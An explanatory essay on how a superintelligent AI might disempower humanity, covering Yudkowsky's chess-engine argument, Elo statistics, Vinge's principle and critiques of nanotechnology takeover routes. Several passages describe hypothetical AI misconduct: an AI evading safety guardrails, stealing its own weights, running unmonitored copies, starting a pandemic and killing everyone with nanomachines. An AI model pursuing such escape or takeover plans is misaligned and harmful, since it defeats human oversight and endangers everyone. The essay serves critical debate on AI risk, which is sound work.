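# Specific takeover mechanisms and the chess-engine argument in the case for AI catastrophe

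## How would an AI take over, and why are there two answers?

Some researchers and writers warn that a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at almost every mental task, including planning and science, could disempower or kill humanity. When asked how, they give two kinds of answer. One is a takeover mechanism, a sequence of physical or social steps that would bring the AI to power or leave humanity dead. The other is the unpredictable-opponent argument, which names no mechanism. Its proponents say that people can expect to lose to a much more capable opponent without knowing which moves it will make, and they usually illustrate this with a game of chess against a computer.

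Eliezer Yudkowsky gave both replies in a single answer at the TED conference in April 2023. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and has worked since 2001 on how to give a powerful AI goals that would not lead it to kill everyone. He had a few days' notice for the talk, *Will superintelligent AI end the world?* The recording runs ten and a half minutes, and nearly half of it is a conversation with Chris Anderson, the head of TED.

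Earlier in the talk, Yudkowsky had compared a fight between people and a smarter AI to a game between an audience member and Stockfish, a leading chess program. He said he could predict who would win but not how either contest would unfold, because if he knew where Stockfish would move, he could play that well himself.

Anderson suggested that before an AI could destroy humanity, it would have to escape its controls and start commanding resources in the real world. He granted that Yudkowsky could not predict how this would happen, but asked him to "just paint one or two possibilities".

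Yudkowsky first explained why the request is hard. He repeated that nobody can predict exactly where a smarter chess program will move, and added a comparison with eleventh-century builders who receive the plans for an air conditioner. Then he sketched some possibilities. The AI might be extraordinarily persuasive, because nobody fully understands the brain, which makes it a good place to look for weaknesses. It might make a virus that gives people a cold and also changes them slightly so that they are easier to persuade. It might design its own synthetic biology, or go past biology to tiny machinery with much stronger chemical bonds, an idea from the literature on molecular nanotechnology. He warned that the further he went in this direction, the harder he would be to follow.

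Anderson summarized Yudkowsky's real guess as something more devious than any of this. Yudkowsky agreed that the AI would be smarter than he is.

The summary was fair. Yudkowsky had offered the examples on request and did not expect any of them in particular. They were also incomplete as takeover mechanisms. An AI that used a virus to make people easier to persuade would still need a laboratory to make it, a way to spread it, and something to persuade people of that would give the AI control. Yudkowsky left out those steps, which is understandable in a short answer on a stage, but a speaker who fills them in gives critics specific claims to examine.

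Yudkowsky did fill them in two years later. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spend three chapters of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a story about an AI called Sable. It gets round its safety guardrails, steals its own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and runs an unmonitored copy of itself. Later it gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, and eventually invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, raises several obstacles to this story. Better security might have prevented both the theft of the weights from the AI company and the use of the laboratories to start a pandemic. Cheap language models could search an AI's memories and emails for signs of malice. Kraus also finds it hard to believe that a plague could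 last for years in a world full of advanced AI without anyone suspecting that an AI had started it.

These are reasonable objections to the Sable story, but it is less clear what they imply for other AIs and other routes to takeover. Kraus concludes only that whether a hostile AI would succeed is an open question, though a reader could easily take the failure of one step in one story as settling it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a real superintelligence would notice the locked laboratory and do something else. That reply relies on the unpredictable-opponent argument, so they still have to defend that argument.

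The argument needs defending, because someone who had no idea whether you would lose could also say roughly "You would lose, and I can't tell you how." Anderson had asked a practical question, and a listener who hears chess in reply may suspect that the speaker has no answer. The listener can check the claim about chess, since there are records of a very large number of games and anyone who doubts the program's strength can play it. There is no such record for humanity against a superintelligence, so the listener has to be convinced in some other way that the AI would be far ahead in intelligence and that this advantage would win the conflict.

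*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies on both answers. Alongside the story of Sable, it compares humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army, without naming any steps. Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", argues the point, and *Resources for Chapter 6* on the book's website lists the questions the chapter takes up. The first is the general question of how AI could beat humanity in a fight. The others are objections people raise once someone names mechanisms: that the AI is stuck inside a computer, that the technology is impossible science fiction, and that inventing it would take too long.

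### Which part of the argument is in dispute

The larger case for AI catastrophe is that people will at some point build AI systems far more capable than humans, that some of those systems will have goals that conflict with ours, and that those systems will be able to win the conflict.

The dispute over mechanisms and chess engines concerns only the third sentence. A person can accept that a hostile superintelligence would win and still think that nobody will build one, or that its makers will give it decent goals. A person can also expect AI systems to have terrible goals but doubt that they would come close to taking over.

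In live discussion, questions about an AI's goals and its ability to take over quickly get mixed together. Anderson's next question at TED was why an AI, which has none of our envy or anger, would want to go in that direction. Yudkowsky answered that a system which always wants more of something will want to use more and more material, and that it could kill people as a side effect, or to stop them from building a rival. This is an argument about goals and, convincing or not, it gives a listener no evidence about whether the AI would succeed. Kraus asks separately how hard it is to give an AI acceptable goals and whether an AI without them could overthrow humanity. On the second question, he objects that "intelligence is not the same as power".

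How much argument the third sentence needs depends on how capable the AI in the first sentence is. Yudkowsky and Soares, as Kraus quotes them, describe an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task and, at the advanced stage, is "smarter than humanity collectively". The second standard is higher, since an AI could outdo each individual scientist and general and still be less capable than eight billion people with their institutions and computers. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a reference page from a project that studies the long-term effects of AI, sets a lower standard than either. Its AI systems are at least as capable as any human at nearly all tasks and substantially better at some. If the first sentence establishes only that level of ability, the claim that AI would win needs considerably more argument.

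AI Impacts also describes two ways in which such systems could win, either of which would be enough for its argument. In the first, an AI destroys humanity quickly, using powerful technology and sophisticated strategy. In the second, AI systems gradually accumulate power and resources because they are better at getting them, until people no longer control the future. Anderson's question fits the first much better. A gradual loss of control might not include any single step that a speaker could name or a critic could refute, just as a company can lose its market without losing it on any particular day.

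The page describes the whole argument as suggestive but not watertight, partly because it depends on how much smarter the AI is and how easily and cheaply it could cause destruction. Nobody has a scale for how much smarter an AI is, but chess players have one for skill at their game, which is probably a good part of why chess appeals so much to people making this case.

### Chess engines and Elo ratings

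A chess engine is a program that analyses a position and picks the moves it rates strongest. Stockfish, the one Yudkowsky named, is free, and volunteers have been improving it since 2008. Its developers say it is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. In 2020 they estimated that the version available then, running on an ordinary four-core processor, could match the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's thinking time. It has been improved many times since, and the latest version, from September 2026, is up to 44 rating points stronger than the one before it.

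Those points belong to the Elo system, named after Arpad Elo. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and only differences between ratings carry any meaning. Given two ratings, the system predicts a score for each player, where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. For a player rated D points below the opponent, the expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

The 400 in the formula is the rating lead at which the stronger player can expect ten points for every one the weaker player gets, as Berg explains in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. The weaker player can therefore expect one point in eleven, or about 0.09 per game. At a deficit of 200 points the formula gives 0.24, and at 800 points it gives about 0.01.

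An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the chance of winning. A player who averages 0.09 over a hundred games has nine points, which could be nine wins and no draws, or eighteen draws and no wins. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (Milvang, 2024) estimates wins and draws separately, using a model built from 7.7 million tournament games. In this model, when a player rated 2500 has the white pieces against one rated 2300, the weaker player wins about 13 per cent of the games and draws another 17 per cent.

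The formula works reasonably well for ordinary differences between human players but is crude at very large gaps, as the official rules partly show. The International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), publishes a table of expected scores that follows a slightly different curve. It gives the weaker player 0.08 at a gap of 400 points, and above 735 points it rounds the expected score down to zero, where the formula still gives about one point in seventy. For most players, FIDE also treats any gap above 400 as exactly 400 when it updates their ratings. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* notes that even with a lead of 500 or 600 points, the favourite would probably give up at least a draw over ten or twenty games.

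Data is also scarce, because very strong players seldom meet very weak ones in serious games. Milvang considers his model good for ratings between 1600 and 2400 but only fairly good from there up to 2600, where he has fewer games. The formula's errors also run in opposite directions for people and engines. Berg compared the formula with about 2.1 million games between people and found that players facing much higher-rated opponents did somewhat better than it predicts. On his estimate, a player rated 2400 playing white against Magnus Carlsen, then rated 2872, would perform like a player rated 2573, although he cautions that this is at the extreme end of his data. In nearly 100,000 games between engines, he found that the weaker engine did worse than the formula predicts. It is hard to know which pattern would hold for a human playing an engine.

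The two ratings in that pairing are also on different scales. Carlsen is still the highest-rated human, at 2804 according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The Computer Chess Rating Lists, which rate engines from their games against one another, had Stockfish at about 3650 in November 2026. The 846-point gap would give Carlsen an expected score of a little under 0.008 per game, or one or two draws in a hundred games. But the engine tester Stefan Pohl rates an older version of Stockfish at 3854 on his own list, which would cut Carlsen's expected score to less than a third of that. Pohl calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks there have been no realistic human-scale numbers for engines since they became superhuman. Subtracting Carlsen's rating from the figure on either list is therefore not really legitimate, and gives only a rough idea of how lopsided the match would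 be.

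## How can you predict the winner without predicting the moves?

In 1966 the magazine *Analog* published Vernor Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!", which Vinge told Strange Horizons was about intelligence amplification. The obvious sequel would have followed the first human with an amplified mind, and Vinge once tried something similar. John Campbell, the magazine's editor, rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." In the account that Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes, Vinge took this as practical advice for writers to keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

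Arbital is a reference site, and Yudkowsky wrote most of its pages on AI. His law, drawn from Vinge's trouble, is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how such a character would think. Authors can get around this a little by spending months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds, or by deciding that a plan which merely sounds clever will work. In a story like Sable's, the writers can use the second method to make the AI's plan succeed, but they cannot show the plan that something much smarter than they are would choose.

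Vinge himself came to the gloomier view that a world with superhuman intelligence would be as unintelligible to us as ours is to a goldfish. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". In a later interview, Lightspeed's *Vernor Vinge*, he said that if you brought Mark Twain into the twenty-first century, he would understand it within a day or two, but you could never explain it to a goldfish.

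If we could know nothing about a superintelligence, we could not know that it would win, and the unpredictable-opponent argument would fail. Yudkowsky agreed with Vinge that we cannot foresee what a smarter agent will do, but thought we can often foresee what it will achieve.

### Vinge's Principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. To see why, suppose you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. On each of your turns, you could make the move Deep Blue would make in your place. You would then play as well as Deep Blue. So if you play worse than Deep Blue, you cannot predict all of its moves.

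Predicting a human champion's exact moves would be even harder. Yudkowsky points out in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) that you would have to foresee the champion's errors as well as the good moves, which is a problem of psychology more than of chess.

One reader of the Arbital page objected that a person could predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its program on paper, given an absurd amount of time. That is correct, but the person could also use those calculations to choose moves, and would then play as well as Deep Blue. The proof still holds because it concerns what people can foresee with their own abilities in the time they have. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, later treated unpredictability as a formal impossibility result in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019).

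The proof shows only that a club player can't predict every move Deep Blue makes. The player might still guess most of them correctly, since many are plain recaptures or the only way out of check, and lose because of the few they didn't expect. The proof also doesn't show who will win, so Yudkowsky needed a different argument for that.

### Kasparov and the lesser grandmaster

Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) describes a game between Kasparov and "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky, who says he plays about two games a year, is far too weak a player to tell the two apart. To guess either man's next move, he can only look for the best move he can see, so in any given position he makes the same guess for both. He therefore asks what he believes when he believes that Kasparov is the better player.

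His answer is that he thinks the game is more likely to end in a position where Kasparov has won than in a draw or a win for Mr. G. There are far too many such positions for him to describe, but a win for Mr. G would still count against his belief. If Kasparov's rating were 100 points higher than Mr. G's, the Elo formula would give him an expected score of about 0.64 points a game. Someone who knew only the two ratings could check that over a long match without understanding the moves.

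The novice would learn little by playing the two men, because he would lose to both. He might even conclude that they were no different. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* is a fable about this kind of mistake. Its Mr. Humman places himself in the top tier of his town's chess club, although most of the other townspeople would name a Mr. Neumann as the champion.

A better-equipped observer could tell Kasparov from Mr. G by their moves. Regan's *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* describes a statistical model that calculates the probability of each move from the player's Elo rating and a computer's evaluation of the move against the alternatives. Such a model gives different forecasts for Kasparov and Mr. G in the same position. The puzzle therefore arises only for an observer much weaker than the players, but people would be that much weaker than a superintelligence.

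In Yudkowsky's other example, which involves no contest, a friend is driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. You can't predict which way he will turn at any junction, but you were confident enough of arriving to get into the car. To have that confidence, you need to know that he wants you to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city.

A reader replied that there is nothing strange about predicting the winner without predicting the moves. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on, because the thermostat responds to changes in the weather. The comparison seems to me only partly right, because a thermostat has no opponent.

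In chess, the two players work towards opposite results on the same board, so you have to compare their skill to predict who will win.

Another reader said that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, yet nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. The best reply in that discussion was that the two predictions require different knowledge. You could work out that the ball would reach the hole just from the chance of it going left or right at every bumper. To work out that Kasparov would win, you would need to know that he was trying to, even if you already knew the chance of every move he might make.

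### RandomBlue

It is surprising that you can predict the winner without predicting the moves, since the moves decide the game. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains this using Deep Blue and an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Yudkowsky's 2008 version used Kasparov instead of Deep Blue. Vingean uncertainty means being less sure of a smarter agent's actions but more sure of their outcome.

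Suppose you see a chess position with Deep Blue to move, and you assign a probability to each legal move. You are not very good at chess, so your probabilities are vague, but they can still be well calibrated, meaning that the moves you give 10 per cent are played about a tenth of the time. You can be calibrated even if you have no idea which moves are more likely. If there are 20 legal moves and you give each 5 per cent, exactly one of the 20 will be played. You can probably do a little better by giving lower probabilities to moves that look suicidal.

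RandomBlue is a computer that picks each move at random, using the probabilities you assigned to Deep Blue's possible moves. If you gave a queen sacrifice a 5 per cent chance, RandomBlue plays it one time in twenty. Before every move, your forecast for RandomBlue is therefore the same as your forecast for Deep Blue.

You should still expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue has no chess knowledge except yours, and while you always play the best move you can see, it plays that move only some of the time and occasionally gives away a piece for nothing.

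The same move can be good news from one opponent and bad news from the other, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose you can't tell whether the queen sacrifice is brilliant or a blunder, but you think it has a 5 per cent chance of being brilliant. You trust Deep Blue to play it if it is brilliant and not otherwise. You therefore forecast a 5 per cent chance that Deep Blue will sacrifice the queen, and RandomBlue plays the move with that same probability.

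Suppose the queen then moves to the square where you can take it. If Deep Blue made the move, the sacrifice is brilliant and you are in trouble. If RandomBlue made it, you have learned nothing about whether the sacrifice works, because RandomBlue chose the move at random. You still think it is 95 per cent likely to be a blunder, so you take the queen.

The same reasoning applies to any unexpected move. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest, so when it plays one you thought unlikely, the move is probably better than you realized. If you assign a total probability of 5 per cent to terrible-looking moves in each position, and treat the positions as independent, each opponent has an 87 per cent chance of playing at least one in 40 moves. If RandomBlue plays one, it is probably a mistake you can exploit.

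You can consistently make the same forecast for every move and different forecasts for the result because your computing power is limited. With unlimited computing power, you could follow every line of play, know whether the sacrifice worked, and combine your forecasts for single moves into a forecast for the whole game. Different forecasts for the result would then be inconsistent. But you have to guess whether the sacrifice works, even though the rules of chess already settle it. Your belief that Deep Blue has seen further than you adds information that your move probabilities don't contain.

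How much the queen sacrifice should worry you depends on how rarely your opponent blunders. Suppose that when the sacrifice is unsound, your opponent still plays it by mistake 2 per cent of the time. If you see it played, you should then be about 72 per cent sure that it is brilliant. If the figure is 10 per cent, you should be only about 34 per cent sure, and taking the queen starts to look sensible. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point without numbers in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks bad, you look for what you missed, but a bad-looking move from someone only moderately better than you may really be bad.

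### What the prediction needs

To predict that an opponent will beat you without predicting its moves, you need evidence that it is more skilled than you, and you need to know what it is trying to achieve. The contest must also be in a rich domain, and the opponent must not start from a lost position. An ordinary game of chess against Stockfish meets all four conditions, so they are easy to overlook.

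Being baffled by an opponent's moves is poor evidence of its skill. RandomBlue would baffle you as often as Deep Blue, and Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that is less competent than people overall but still surprises them, because it searches among options they find hard to handle. The evidence of chess programs' skill came from their results. According to *Chess and Informatics*, programs could defeat club players in the 1960s, one first won a game against a master in 1978, and another won a match against a grandmaster in 1988. Deep Blue then beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5. That margin was weak evidence that Deep Blue was better than Kasparov, but strong evidence that it was better than you. Even experts can misjudge a new opponent by its moves. According to a Future of Life Institute document, human professionals thought that the Go program AlphaGo was making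 mistakes.

In chess you can normally assume that your opponent wants to win. If Kasparov were trying to let a child beat him, his skill would be a reason to expect him to lose. Similarly, a superintelligence's ability is no reason to expect a conflict unless its goals clash with ours, so the chess argument depends on a separate argument that they would. The chess argument may not require knowing the AI's final goal, however. Arbital's example is a giant alien machine full of pipes and superconducting cables. You could guess that the cables carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.

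A domain is **rich** if it is too complicated for perfect play, so that a better player can find options a weaker one missed. AISafety.info's *What is Vinge's principle?* counts chess as rich because it has too many strategies for us to find the best ones. It also counts fields such as geopolitics, where nothing we know about how they work firmly limits what someone could achieve. Yudkowsky is stricter in *Logical game*, where he says that chess confined to the board is not rich, but real-world chess is, because a player could bribe, drug or shoot the opponent.

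This disagreement hardly affects a bet on Stockfish, which can beat you within the rules of chess. It matters more when someone imagines a superintelligence winning by a method that nobody knew was possible. Chess played by the rules has no example of that, since both players know every legal move from the start.

Complexity alone is also not enough, because skill has to affect the outcome. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that no intelligence could predict a pinball's path for more than 12 bounces, so a smarter player would have no advantage when betting on the thirteenth.

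The inference fails in tic-tac-toe. The game is so small that most adults can learn to play it perfectly, and perfect play always secures at least a draw. Suppose you start in the centre and a superintelligence replies in the middle of the top row, when you expected a corner. In chess an unexpected reply would worry you, but here you can check it and see that it is a mistake. You take the top-left corner, which threatens to complete a diagonal, so the superintelligence has to block at the bottom right. You then take the middle of the left column, threatening both that column and the middle row, and the superintelligence can block only one of them. Even an opponent that never made mistakes could only have drawn against your perfect play.

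The prediction depends on the starting position. A beginner who can give checkmate on the next move will beat Stockfish by playing it. Smaller advantages can matter too. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* argues that luck or small asymmetries often let an ordinary human beat a superintelligence. Chess players can use handicap games to test how large a disadvantage skill can overcome.

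### An 800-point gap and Stockfish 17

Elo ratings quantify the prediction. A player rated 800 points below an opponent is expected to score one point in 101 games. The stronger player therefore wins about 99 per cent of the games if that point comes from a single win, or about 98 per cent if it comes from two draws.

The calculation doesn't use any information about moves, so you could do it without knowing how a knight moves, and the result would be the same whichever opening the players chose. Ratings would also distinguish Deep Blue from RandomBlue, even though your forecasts of their moves are identical, because ratings depend on results and RandomBlue would lose many games.

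Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in 2025 in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of If Anyone Builds It. Their example is again Stockfish, now version 17. A footnote gives the explanation based on limited computing power: when a smarter player's move surprises you, you learn something new about the consequences of rules you already knew. They then extend the point to AIs that act in the real world, writing that the smarter such AIs are, the harder it is to predict exactly what they will do, and the easier it is to predict that they will reach the outcome they are steering toward.

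The first half of that claim goes beyond what the chess examples show. Yudkowsky's novice is exactly as unsure of Kasparov's next move as of Mr. G's, although Kasparov is the better player. Once an opponent is far enough ahead of you, more skill doesn't necessarily make its moves harder to guess. The argument doesn't need this half, because the novice still has good reason to bet on Kasparov.

The important claim is that you can predict the winner, and in chess, ratings and match results support it. Outside chess, it holds only if the AI's skill affects the outcome enough and its starting position is good enough. Stockfish's record cannot establish either condition for a conflict with humanity.

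## Why did molecular nanotechnology become the standard example, and how was it attacked?

When asked how an AI could turn intelligence into physical power, Yudkowsky has usually answered with molecular nanotechnology. The idea comes from Eric Drexler, an American engineer who described it for the public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked it out in more detail in a 1991 thesis. Drexler proposed shrinking a factory, with its belts, gears and arms, until the arms were placing single molecules or atoms.

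Chemists mostly make molecules by putting the ingredients in a liquid or gas and letting them bump into each other. They can choose the temperature and pressure, but not which molecule lands where. A machine that could control this might build a huge range of things, including a copy of itself. If each machine took a day to make a copy, one machine would become more than a billion in 30 days.

Most scientists doubted that anyone could build what Drexler had designed. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who simulates materials at this scale, considers some of their criticism unfair, especially the charge of pseudoscience, but thinks the engineering obstacles are extreme and may be insurmountable. He wrote his essay, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), because of a short passage by Yudkowsky.

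### From a beaker to the bloodstream

The passage is in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. His second reason is that an AI with enough cognitive power and a reasonable channel for affecting the world would easily gain overwhelming capabilities that did not depend on human infrastructure. He says he usually gives nanotechnology as the example.

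In his example, the AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to some of the many firms that will make the corresponding proteins and ship them back. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a "first-stage nanofactory" that builds the real nanomachinery.

The nanomachinery then builds what Yudkowsky called diamondoid bacteria, which run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They spread around the world, perhaps by joining into miniature rockets or jets that ride the jet stream. They then hide in people's blood until a timer goes off and everyone on Earth "suddenly falls over dead within the same second".

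The route starts with proteins because the AI would have no tools for handling molecules. A protein folds into its shape without such tools, and a well-chosen set of proteins might then stick together in the right arrangement. Drexler had also expected engineered proteins to come first.

Yudkowsky does not say which proteins would form the factory or how it would then build in diamond. The rest of *AGI Ruin* does not depend on those details, but it repeatedly uses nanotechnology as a measure of an AI's power. To show how capable a well-behaved AI would have to be to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, Yudkowsky imagines nanomachines that find and burn the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He adds that he doesn't advocate this.

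### What the example has to do

Yudkowsky calls the route his "lower-bound model", meaning that it illustrates the least a superintelligence could do rather than forecasting what it would do. Drexler, a human working with the computers of 1991, found designs that physics seemed to allow. Yudkowsky reasons that something far more intelligent could do at least as much, and would probably find something better. Similarly, if a club player can see how to beat you from some position, Stockfish can beat you from it too, perhaps more quickly.

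Someone who offers the story only as a lower bound can therefore dismiss the complaint that it is oddly specific. But the mechanism still has to be feasible, and it has to be within reach of an AI that starts with an internet connection and some money. At best, Drexler's calculations show that his machines could exist, not that anyone could get from a beaker of proteins to the first one.

Yudkowsky explained why he preferred nanotechnology as an example in a discussion of a later essay by titotal, *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*. When a reader suggested that people would accept engineered pandemics more easily, Yudkowsky replied that an AI that killed everyone with a disease would also kill the people who keep its computers running, so it needs its own industry first. He suggested it might take over algae, which are already solar-powered, self-copying factories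 a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, and make them build the computing hardware it needed.

He also worried that a pandemic would start people thinking about "Hollywood movie plots", in which the heroes beat the disease and then hunt down the AI in its hiding place. He wanted them to understand that they would just fall over dead. Nanotechnology gives the AI its own industry and removes the fight that an audience might imagine winning.

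The drawback of this convenience is that one technology has to solve nearly everything that makes a takeover difficult. Making AI chips currently takes a global economy, and in Yudkowsky's story the AI replaces it without long supply chains or years of slow experiments. A commenter on bhauth's *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials* pointed out that this is the claim people want evidence for.

### Protein folding

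The first critics attacked the use of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. After a cell makes the chain, the chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. To order proteins that will form a factory, the AI has to know in advance how the chains will fold.

According to *AGI Ruin*, critics used to ask how Yudkowsky knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers. Some appealed to complexity theory. A protein chain can fold in an enormous number of ways, and computer scientists consider the problem of finding the best fold intractable in the worst case.

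But an AI would not need to solve the worst case. Proteins fold reliably in every living cell, and evolution could hardly have improved them if each small change to a chain had scrambled its shape. The AI could also choose proteins whose folding is easy to predict. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought folding was the hardest or least likely step on the route, and he argued only that a superintelligence could manage special cases chosen in this way.

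In 2020 the AI company DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shapes of natural proteins very accurately. AlphaFold 2 is far from a superintelligence and doesn't need a planet-sized computer. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that people now raise the old objection less often, and implies that AlphaFold 2 is the reason.

The sarcasm is fair as a reply to that objection, but AlphaFold 2 did not solve the whole problem the AI would face. It relies partly on the sequences of related proteins from other species, because two places in the chain that tend to change together probably touch when the protein folds. A protein invented from scratch may have no relatives to compare. The AI also has to work in the opposite direction, starting with a job and finding a protein that will do it. Yudkowsky accepted this point, saying that his route needs a way to put in a chemical function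 and get out a protein that performs it in a wet environment, which AlphaFold 2 doesn't provide.

He still thinks the episode should worry sceptics. In his view, people who reasoned in 2008 the way sceptics of nanomachines do now would have concluded that protein folding was hopeless, even for a superintelligence. That is a good reason to distrust confident claims of impossibility, but AlphaFold 2 learned from a large database of real proteins that scientists had spent decades measuring, and there is no such database of working nanofactories.

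### Trial and error

*Contra EY* (2022), published a week after Yudkowsky's list, asks whether an AI could destroy us without trial and error. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that it could not do so with nanobots. Even if self-copying nanobots are possible, the essay says, inventing them would take focused physical research, which today would have to involve top human-run laboratories. Critics of this step add that most of what the AI would need to learn is specific to nanomachines, so it couldn't learn it from unrelated experiments.

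Succeeding in a single attempt is hard because many things have to go right at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first factory has 100 features that all have to work, and that the AI is 95 per cent sure of each. If the errors are independent, the factory has about a 0.6 per cent chance of working first time. At 99 per cent certainty for each feature, the chance is still only about 37 per cent.

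A superintelligence might change those numbers. It could look for designs with fewer features, or build in spares. It could study existing data far more closely than people have, and invent better ways to simulate the parts it cared about. It could also email a laboratory and interest the staff in running an experiment it needed. Yudkowsky's route also allows the AI to order a second batch of proteins.

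Much therefore depends on how many batches it needs. With three or four, the route would be roughly as Yudkowsky described it, but several hundred would require a research programme lasting years, with staff, equipment and a growing number of people who might wonder what it was for. One critic concluded that an AI's operators could probably delay nanobots by years and use the time to study the AI, if they wanted to and had some cooperation from the rest of the world.

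### Two carbon atoms

titotal went after the stage that follows, in which the machinery builds in diamond. He found no trace of "diamondoid bacteria" in the scientific literature, and the earliest use he could find anywhere was on Twitter in September 2021. He concluded that Yudkowsky had made the phrase up. To most chemists, a diamondoid is one of a family of small cage-shaped hydrocarbons. Drexler's followers use the word for almost any stiff, strongly bonded solid, including sapphire, which has neither the elements nor the structure of diamond.

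The technology behind the phrase did have a research history, under the name diamondoid mechanosynthesis. Mechanosynthesis uses mechanical force to hold reactive molecules in exactly the right place so that they bond. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two theorists following Drexler, became the main figures in the Nanofactory Collaboration. They planned to get mechanosynthesis working on diamond, build complex structures with it under program control, run many such operations in parallel, and then build a nanofactory. The first three steps were supposed to be finished by 2023, with nanofactories on the market by 2030.

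Almost everyone in the project worked on theory. titotal picks out one paper that simulated about the simplest job a nanofactory could have, which is to pick up a pair of carbon atoms, put it on a diamond surface, and take the tool away. A tool can't grip and release single atoms the way a hand can a brick, so it has to bond to them chemically. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping your hand away.

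The simulated tool was a diamondoid cage that held its cargo with two atoms of germanium or silicon. It was stable on its own, but two loaded tools tended to fuse and become useless if they met. A tool could also spoil itself by pulling hydrogen atoms off its neighbour, so a factory would have to keep its tools apart.

Putting the carbon pair down was easy because bonding it to the surface released about 3 electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single atoms). Pulling the tool away without the pair was much harder. It took about 5 electronvolts, more than the tool needed to rip the pair back off the surface. In the simulations, the germanium tool failed to leave the carbon behind four times out of five, and the silicon tool failed every time. In a later paper's more advanced simulation, the germanium tool worked every time. titotal thought this result unlikely but admitted he didn't know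 enough about the method to judge it properly.

Only one experimental team joined the project, led by Philip Moriarty, a University of Nottingham physicist who had criticized Drexler's ideas in a 2004 debate. The work began in 2008. Moriarty told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface.

The researchers used an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a very sharp tip. On silicon, if the tip loses its atomic point, a pulse of voltage or a gentle push into the surface will usually restore it. On diamond, they had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there, and move it back. They needed a clear image to tell whether any atoms had landed where they wanted them. They switched to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch with the tip, but they never placed a carbon atom on diamond.

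titotal found hardly any work on the subject after 2013 and called it "fairly dead", although one reader knew of two or perhaps three companies still pursuing it. Other kinds of nanotechnology were doing better. Researchers had made a chemical arm that could carry a molecule from one side to the other and drop it, and had folded DNA into boxes and flasks. One team had used a DNA robot against tumours in mice. But Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that, 33 years after IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms, nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe.

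titotal's guess was that, at the rate of research in 2023, Drexler's kind of nanotechnology would take at least 60 years, if it ever came. He also recalled some earlier guesses. In 1995 Drexler was giving a rough date of 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky expected it by 2010 at the latest.

He then asked how much machine learning might change this over the next decade or so, assuming no sudden explosion of intelligence. Machine learning could speed up some quantum calculations, make larger ones feasible, sort microscope images, repair tips and position atoms. In his own research in 2023, AI mostly helped with coding and funding applications. He thought theory would still not replace experiment, because nobody can solve the quantum equations exactly except for tiny systems, and good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Someone would still have to order parts, prepare samples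 and find out why the last experiment had failed.

The investigation is good evidence that diamond is a terrible material to start with. The 60-year figure is much less well supported, as titotal would probably agree. One small team's ten months of work are little guide to what a large, well-funded effort could have done, and he was describing the machine learning tools of 2023.

### A million superintelligences

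Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that titotal had missed the main question, which was whether a million superintelligences could produce this technology in a few years. He expected that many to exist by 2030. He agreed that ordinary human science was unlikely to produce it within our lifetimes. But he thought insights would come easily to superintelligences, so either experimental data or computing power would limit their progress. They could supply far more of both than nanotechnology researchers had ever had, though nobody knew how much was enough.

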